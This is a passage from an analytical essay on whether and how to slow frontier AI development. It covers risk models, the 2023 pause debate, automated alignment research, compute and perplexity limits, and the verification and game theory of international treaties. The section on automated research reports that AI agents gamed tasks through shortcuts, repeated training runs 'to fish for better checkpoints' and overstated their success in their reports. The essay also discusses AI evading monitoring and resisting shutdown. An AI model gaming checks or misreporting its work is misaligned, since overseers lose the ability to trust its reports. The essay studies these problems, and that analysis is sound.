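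Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is harder to track because the joint statement gives no median date for them. It says only that they don't expect strong AGI soon and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find and say they plan a book on their own view for 2027.

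*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* shared a prediction that already looks wrong. Their joint statement held that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, only a year after the statement. According to a comment in the forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The proof does not meet that test, but an assistant that anyone could trust to book a flight without checking its work probably would.

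## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Delaying powerful AI reduces the risk only if people use the extra time well. In the formula, f is the share of the risk they would remove in that time. Ana, Boris and Clara all set f at 0.5, but people who work on AI safety disagree widely about it. Ana, who wanted the slowdown, would oppose it if she thought f was below 0.3.

Four views are common:

- Safety improves through work on successive models. Researchers find faults in one model, fix them and carry the lessons to the next, so a halt takes away the evidence they need.
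- Alignment is far from solved and capabilities are growing fast, so time is what researchers lack most.
- AI systems will soon do much of the safety research themselves. A short slowdown once they can is worth more than a long one now.
- Present methods will not align a superintelligence however long people work on them. Only a very long ban would help, by leaving time to find a different approach.

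How much a slowdown would improve safety depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. Someone who expects AI to do the safety research might think a six-month slowdown would help very little now but quite a lot in two years. Someone who thinks present safety methods won't work would expect almost no benefit at either time.

### What a few months could buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the risk of losing control of AI during the 18 months in which, at full speed, it would go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan takes the 75% risk for that period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

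The model adds up the danger month by month. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model. With Gan's fitted value, the danger halves every 2.9 months if the company puts all its computing power into safety.

Suppose the company does this for 5.8 months, long enough for two halvings, and then resumes development at the old speed. Leaving out the danger during the pause itself, the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research really is:

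| Productivity of safety research | Halvings in 5.8 months | Risk left, starting from 75% | Risk left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 2 | 29% | 2.6% |
| Half of that | 1 | 50% | 5.1% |
| A quarter of that | 0.5 | 62% | 7.2% |
| Zero | 0 | 75% | 10% |

The last column starts from Ana's risk estimate. She needs the slowdown to bring the risk below 7%, so she should support it if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes and oppose it if the research is a quarter as productive.

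Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan fitted its productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the model's results follow from those judgments and can't be used to test them. The model is still useful for showing how much a regulator would have to know. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger at roughly 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. In the model, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the fitted value.

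In Gan's model, extra time alone doesn't make AI safer and can make it more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger AI system from the danger of keeping one in use. Spreading the same improvements over more months leaves the danger of each step unchanged and adds months of exposure to the systems already running.

The model also assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will still protect people from much stronger ones. People were already arguing about that assumption in 2023.

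### The 2023 pause debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on existential risk, held a week of essays on whether to campaign for a pause. The most discussed case against one was Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Developers have to watch how it behaves, correct it and try again.
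2. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align "pretty well".
3. There had been something like a pause before. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and they produced a lot of theory that turned out to be little use.
4. When the pause ended, capabilities would jump, leaving no time to watch and correct just when it mattered most.

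Belrose was also optimistic about the methods. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts all those numbers to improve the model's performance. Belrose expected this to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help the model score well.

Critics in the comments disputed the word "align", arguing that a model that gives answers people like may have learned to behave well in general or only in situations like those in its training, and that researchers could not tell which by looking inside it. One critic added that training rewards planning and gathering knowledge, and that a very good planner might find that power over people served its goals. Belrose replied that the question was whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and that language models so far suggested it does.

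If the critics were right, researchers still had plenty to learn from GPT-4. Safety research had also made more progress in the earlier period than Belrose suggested. Belrose's main example of recent progress was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. But researchers had already shown by 2017 that this method worked in video games and on simulated robots.

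People in the field disagreed about a pause at the time. Some of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 counted "advocating for an unhelpful pause" among their movement's mistakes. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good.

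No government imposed a pause, so researchers got the stronger models that Belrose wanted them to have. They also saw problems that GPT-4 was too weak to cause, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Belrose's supporters can say that a pause would have hidden this problem. Opponents can reply that the problem would not exist yet if there had been a pause, and that three years of watching and correcting did not prevent it.

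Belrose's forecast of gradual progress has held up less well. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden leaps in capability, and that leaps were unlikely by default because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is evidence against that forecast. By Belrose's own reasoning, this favors measures that keep progress gradual, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman now propose.

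### Would stored-up computing power cause a jump?

The worry that AI abilities would jump suddenly after a pause is usually called hardware overhang. A model's abilities depend on its developers' methods and how much computing power they use. If a pause stops companies from training stronger models while chipmakers keep making better chips, the companies can train far stronger models as soon as the pause ends.

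Estimates of the jump after three years range from 2.3 times to 64 times. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which gives 2.3 times as much after three years and 16 times as much after ten. A commenter on the 2024 post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* multiplied together three fourfold improvements in chips and got 64 times after three years. Gan's assumption that a company's total computing power doubles every six months also gives 64 times. Gan's assumed growth is faster than Belrose's because it includes buying more chips as well as better ones.

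The size of the jump therefore depends largely on whether companies keep buying chips that they cannot use to train stronger models. They probably would, at least during a short pause, since they can use the chips to serve customers and switch them to training later. If a long pause frightened off investors, companies would have fewer chips to switch over and could not quickly make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time needed for a major upgrade to a chip factory at about two years, and for building Meta's largest planned data centre at four to five.

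The overhang argument also assumes that the pause ends abruptly. AI Impacts points out in *Cruxes for overhang* that what companies could do with their chips doesn't matter while a limit on training holds and nobody can evade it. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. Belrose doubted they would do this carefully, and thought companies would still have more computing power at each stage than they would have had without a pause.

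But more computing power doesn't have to mean faster progress. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original path using an eighth of that power for capability research instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The stored-up chips then make AI safer, provided somebody holds the company to that path.

Finally, the harm from the jump has to outweigh the benefit of the delay. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that people often skip this comparison. The jump is a side effect of the pause, and one should not assume it is larger than the main effect without estimating both.

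During a pause, companies can accumulate better methods as well as more chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in how developers build models and assessed which ones a limit on hardware would have prevented. Limiting each developer to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny amount by industry standards, would have prevented only about half. A pause that restricted chips but allowed research would therefore still leave companies with better methods at the end.

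A pause becomes more fragile the longer it lasts, because anyone who breaks the agreement benefits sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when a pause begins. After two years in which everyone has complied, the follower needs less than six months, because computing power has kept growing.

Some people suspect that the overhang argument is mainly an excuse. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes any later overhang bigger. This makes Altman look inconsistent, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is strong against a pause that leaves chipmaking alone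 and ends on a fixed date, but weak against a limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

### Leaving the research to AI

If AI could do safety research, a company running thousands of AI systems as researchers might do years of work in a few months. It would then make sense to save a slowdown until AI is good enough to do that research. Several experiments in 2026 tested how close AI was to that point.

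In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This alignment problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

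The success was limited. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, they found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without doing the task they had been given.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on known faults such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison was somewhat unequal, since it set the agents' best methods against the humans' one-shot ideas.

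*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how fast models are improving at research. It tested whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Most of the eight tasks involved building better models, and the benchmark for each was the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing power, an efficiency of 2.3 times theirs (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4's efficiency was 0.03 times theirs. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

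On this measure, research assistants are now about 85 times as efficient as they would have been if progress had stopped at GPT-4. That supports Belrose and others who think time is worth more later. But the assistants also speed up capability research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 warns that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. Better research assistants raise f only if companies put enough of them to work on safety, and a well-timed slowdown is one way to make that happen.

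In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) described a less impressive result. They asked two models to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 privately described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' reports made their work look more successful and original than it was.

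Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran a similar experiment in August, found no fundamentally new method either. But none of the human experts' submissions to TasteVal contained a new component, so the tasks may not have called for one.

### Checking the results

These experiments mostly covered problems where a computer can score the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research can't be scored this way. Nobody can safely give a very powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for honesty, and judge how much it proves.

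Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, think automated research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't sabotaging it. Training rewards agents for work that convinces human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make the same mistakes, because they are copies of the same model. Suppose five checks each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If they always fail together, it is 30%. A company that confused these two cases could release a dangerous model while believing it was safe.

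In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Judging research plans seems even harder for AI models. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agreed with the labels about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

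People interpret all these results according to what they already believe about f. Someone who expects AI to do the research notices that agents already beat people on measurable problems and are improving every few months, and concludes, as Wen and colleagues do, that people should concentrate on designing better measures. Someone who thinks time is scarce notices that the agents cheat and exaggerate, and wants time now to develop ways of checking their work before anyone has to depend on it. Belrose's allies can point out that nobody would have discovered either the abilities or the cheating without the new models.

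The results support higher estimates of f for faults that researchers can measure, but are much weaker evidence about faults that a capable model might hide. A more informative experiment would be to plant hidden faults in some models, ask teams of agents to assess the models, and measure how often the agents' reports are confident but wrong.

A late slowdown also depends on recognising the right moment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. If it can do AI research, it may find methods that make up for any limit on chips. The research ability that would make a late slowdown so productive would therefore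 also make it harder to enforce. Gan adds that a late pause cannot undo risks people have already run.

### If present methods cannot work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a few extra months would achieve little at any stage. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable, long-term moratorium "may be the only way to buy enough time". Specialised systems for biology and medicine could continue, and governments could lift the ban once there was justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares add that alignment requires serial effort, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would not shorten the work as much as one might hope.

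On this view, f is close to zero for a short slowdown and rises only over a much longer period, though nobody can say how long. The institute's report leaves what to do during the moratorium mostly to be decided later. Belrose's objection applies fully here, because researchers would spend years without the systems they most need to understand. Gyges rejects the premise in a 2026 blog post, *Against Doom & Pause AI*, regarding AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are but perhaps more so. Gyges would manage AI's risks much as we manage theirs.

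### Tools and agents

Some of this disagreement may come from different pictures of what advanced AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

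Field did not ask what extra time would achieve, but the two pictures suggest different answers. A delay adds little if people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, because they can learn from each failure. It could help more if they can't, because they have to solve the problem before the failure happens. Respondents' preferences fit this. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always just turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8.

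About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals might all resist being switched off. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People less familiar with it were more likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

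The evidence that familiarity with the terms makes people worry more about AI is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The respondents' jobs would also produce it, since safety researchers know the terms and worry about the risks. Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

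Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on their views. The readings took only a few minutes and the groups were small, but if respondents simply lacked information, the readings should have had more effect. Some experts evidently know the argument for instrumental convergence and reject it. Even among respondents who were more familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

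## Whether governments could impose a slowdown and keep it

Ana gave the slowdown an even chance of holding, and Boris gave it one in ten. The probability they were estimating, s, depends on six steps. Officials have to notice the danger, pass a rule, find something measurable to limit, check that companies comply, bring in rival countries, and lift the rule when it has served its purpose. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six succeed is 53%, close to Ana's estimate. At 68% per step, it is 10%, which is Boris's estimate. So people who disagree only moderately about how governments would do at each step can end up far apart on s.

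The later steps may also be more likely than they look today, because one event could make several steps easier. An accident frightening enough to lead Congress to pass a law, for example, might also make other governments more willing to sign a treaty.

### Noticing the danger

American officials acknowledge gaps in their own government's defenses against AI threats. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of whom work or have worked for the US government. Asked for the most significant gaps, 59% named the speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

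In their written answers, many respondents said the government underestimates how fast AI is improving and has too few technical staff to judge it. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They also said the government cannot test models independently, so it has to take companies' claims on trust. Cybersecurity Dive noted the resulting risk of regulatory capture, in which officials who depend on companies for their understanding of AI write rules that suit those companies. Respondents also knew of no mechanism for acting if a warning sign of loss of control appeared.

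The institute recruited through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so the sample may over-represent people who already worry about AI. People also tend to think their own department needs more staff. But these are the officials who would have to notice the danger, and they don't claim to be ready.

The abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). People inside the AI companies can observe these abilities best. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside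 evaluators working on its premises will monitor these figures. This would help a government if it had staff to read the figures and if other companies were willing to supply them too.

### Passing a rule

LEAP's question about restricted releases is a modest test of political will. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. People who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers due to take effect under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. People who expected a later restriction replied that governments have less reason to act if companies hold models back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate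 how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

The June order against two of Anthropic's models showed that the US government can use an export-control directive to act against a particular model without waiting for Congress, though the order did not count as a slowdown.

Blocking a release falls far short of a slowdown, though, because the company can still use the model internally, which is where AI would automate AI research. In the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of an enforced international pause by 2030 were 3% and 5%. Different people made those estimates three years earlier, but the gap between these figures and 50% gives some idea of how much harder a pause would be.

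European experts were similarly doubtful in mid-2024. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry using a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that maps disagreements instead of seeking a consensus. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 86% thought robust instruments of global AI governance were desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought they were likely. About half wanted severe restrictions on ever larger models within a few years, but only 9% thought these were likely. Some 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up.

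The 28% is only six of 22 people, so the exact figures mean little. Their ratings of what makes regulation last are more useful. They rated enough money and staff for enforcement highest, ahead of how the law defines AI or sorts it by risk. One noted that the AI Act took years to draft and still struck many people as rushed.

In Congress, the publication Transformer counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI in early December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much more they would do:

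- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and his colleagues expect in 2027. According to Transformer, the Democrats' victory in the November midterms has made strong legislation much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence goes further than all three but is not law either.

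Narrow rules seem to win support more easily. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would keep AI out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and 96% of respondents to the national security survey agreed that a human must make that decision. Most respondents (61%) also supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed it. They were split on the general balance between speed and safety, with 38% choosing "balanced", 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. About three-quarters thought testing and evaluation would be effective against catastrophic risks, while international coordination ranked lowest, at 44%.

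### Measuring what the rule limits

A law that slows AI down has to limit something measurable, usually computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

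But better methods get more ability out of the same computing power. The institute cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run at the lower threshold could then produce what had once required a run at the upper one. This is the main reason the institute would restrict research as well.

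OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss is the average, over all N tokens in a test, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

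loss = −(1/N) · Σ log(probability given to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' prediction error, or loss, on private code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Under his proposal, companies would agree on a first loss limit and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard, for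 instance by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure because it falls when developers find better methods as well as when they buy more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it "directionally much better than just compute". Perplexity also shows how little time there may be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

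Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and so miss whatever it gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan's comparison, which the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out, pairs the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of ability:

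| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. They could shift the number by changing the training recipe or the format of the test. And if a limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

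Losses also can't be compared directly between companies, because each company tests on its own code. Only the trends are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 0.9 and 0.6, and the second looks far closer to the limit. Companies could fix this by averaging loss per character instead of per token and sharing a test, as long as they kept the test out of everybody's training data.

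The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, and it seems to rule out using perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan would track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A slowdown could also limit what companies do instead of what their models can do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would cap the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable. A workable definition of capabilities work would have to slow progress substantially, hold up when companies relabel their work, and be simple enough for experts to agree on. They point out that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would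 meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it would leave companies free to use the rest of their computing power for safety and for serving outside users, but it would also cause continual argument about what counts as safety research.

### Verifying compliance

Under Pachocki's scheme, each company would score itself on code that nobody else can see. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits names an outside verifier. Kaplan would rely on evaluators who work inside the companies. His approach could well be enough between American companies, which answer to the same courts, but it is much harder to imagine Chinese evaluators working inside Anthropic, or American ones inside a Chinese military laboratory.

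The draft treaty would therefore have governments track the chips. They would find existing ones through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors at those sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

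Governments would have to police the research restrictions differently. The institute thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could keep watch through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a small team with a better training method is easier to hide than a large data centre, which draws a great deal of power.

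The institute believes its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. It concedes that a state could run a secret project, and that a state that openly broke the treaty could move quickly because its chips would still exist. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) mentions a stronger arrangement in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. But Finke plans for the case in which no such system exists and the great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations.

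### Bringing in rivals

A slowdown that only careful developers obey could leave the world worse off. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence of Chinese competition, he cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

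Supporters of a treaty largely agree that China would soon catch up if America stopped alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the nearest Chinese company would do so in about six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The dispute is over whether China would join a treaty.

It is common to assume that each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test this with a game between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins there is no such risk. The payoffs are:

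- 1 for winning safely.
- 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- −C for both states if anyone loses control.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^k, where k = 0.15/σ.

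Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. Suppose that losing control is four times as bad as winning is good, so that C is 4. Each state's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

In the world Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each state does best by matching its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if it races. Both would rather pause together than race together, but each has to trust the other to pause.

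More generally, let r be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Self-interest favours pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W · (1 − e^(−k)) · r/0.15 − 1

and pausing even if the rival races if

C ≥ 0.85 · W · (e^k − 1) · r/0.15 − 1

For the two equal states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does, so no treaty is needed. The thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, because there is less to gain from winning.

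The model can also produce the outcome critics fear, in which a careful leader gives a careless rival an opening. Suppose C is 2 and the frontrunner is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The frontrunner should then pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race, because racing against a paused frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

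The model shows that racing isn't always the selfish choice, but two of its assumptions favor pausing. In the terms of the earlier formula, extra care removes all the risk and nothing is lost by delay, so two states that pause are safe and still have a 50% chance each of winning the prize. The results also depend heavily on the 15% figure. If a government believed that racing carried a 1% risk and gave the same advantage in speed, the two thresholds would rise to about 38 and 171. A leader who doubts the danger will race, even if they think extinction would be just as terrible as other leaders do.

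Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. But the evidence is mixed, since President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more players would probably make a pause harder to sustain. They also suggest that continuing development with more attention to safety might be rational in some conditions, which would favour something like conditional pacing.

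### The power to enforce it

Some opponents fear the enforcers more than they fear China. A government that tracks every large group of chips, monitors training runs and questions researchers about their work could abuse those powers. The draft treaty acknowledges this. The institute replies that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold that power. It adds that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research, and that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse.

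LEAP's forecasts lend some support to the first part of the reply. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the group to stay about the same. But the forecasts don't cover how an enforcement system would change those odds. The reply also depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, the new powers would exist for a long time before they prevented anything.

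### Ending the rule

Finke's paper is mostly about how a slowdown should end, which has had less attention than how it should begin. Its limit on training computation is much like the one in the draft treaty, but the two proposals handle time very differently.

| | Draft treaty (November 2025) | Finke (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | A coalition that the US and China lead, with the aim of including every country | NATO members and China, with some countries still outside |
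| Limits | Training computation and research that leads towards superintelligence | Training computation |
| Length | As long as the danger lasts, possibly decades | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Grounds for loosening | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus, controls on misuse, a global AI project | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties accept |
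| If nobody agrees | The limits stay | The agreement ends |

Finke grades possible conditions for ending a slowdown on how accurately they track the danger, how easily people can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to each country, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. No condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed when the date arrives. Progress in safety research and preparedness tracks the danger best, but people would argue about whether it had happened, and companies with money at stake would try to meet the wording of the condition rather than its purpose. Finke therefore postpones the choice and gives the new organisation five years to work out proper conditions.

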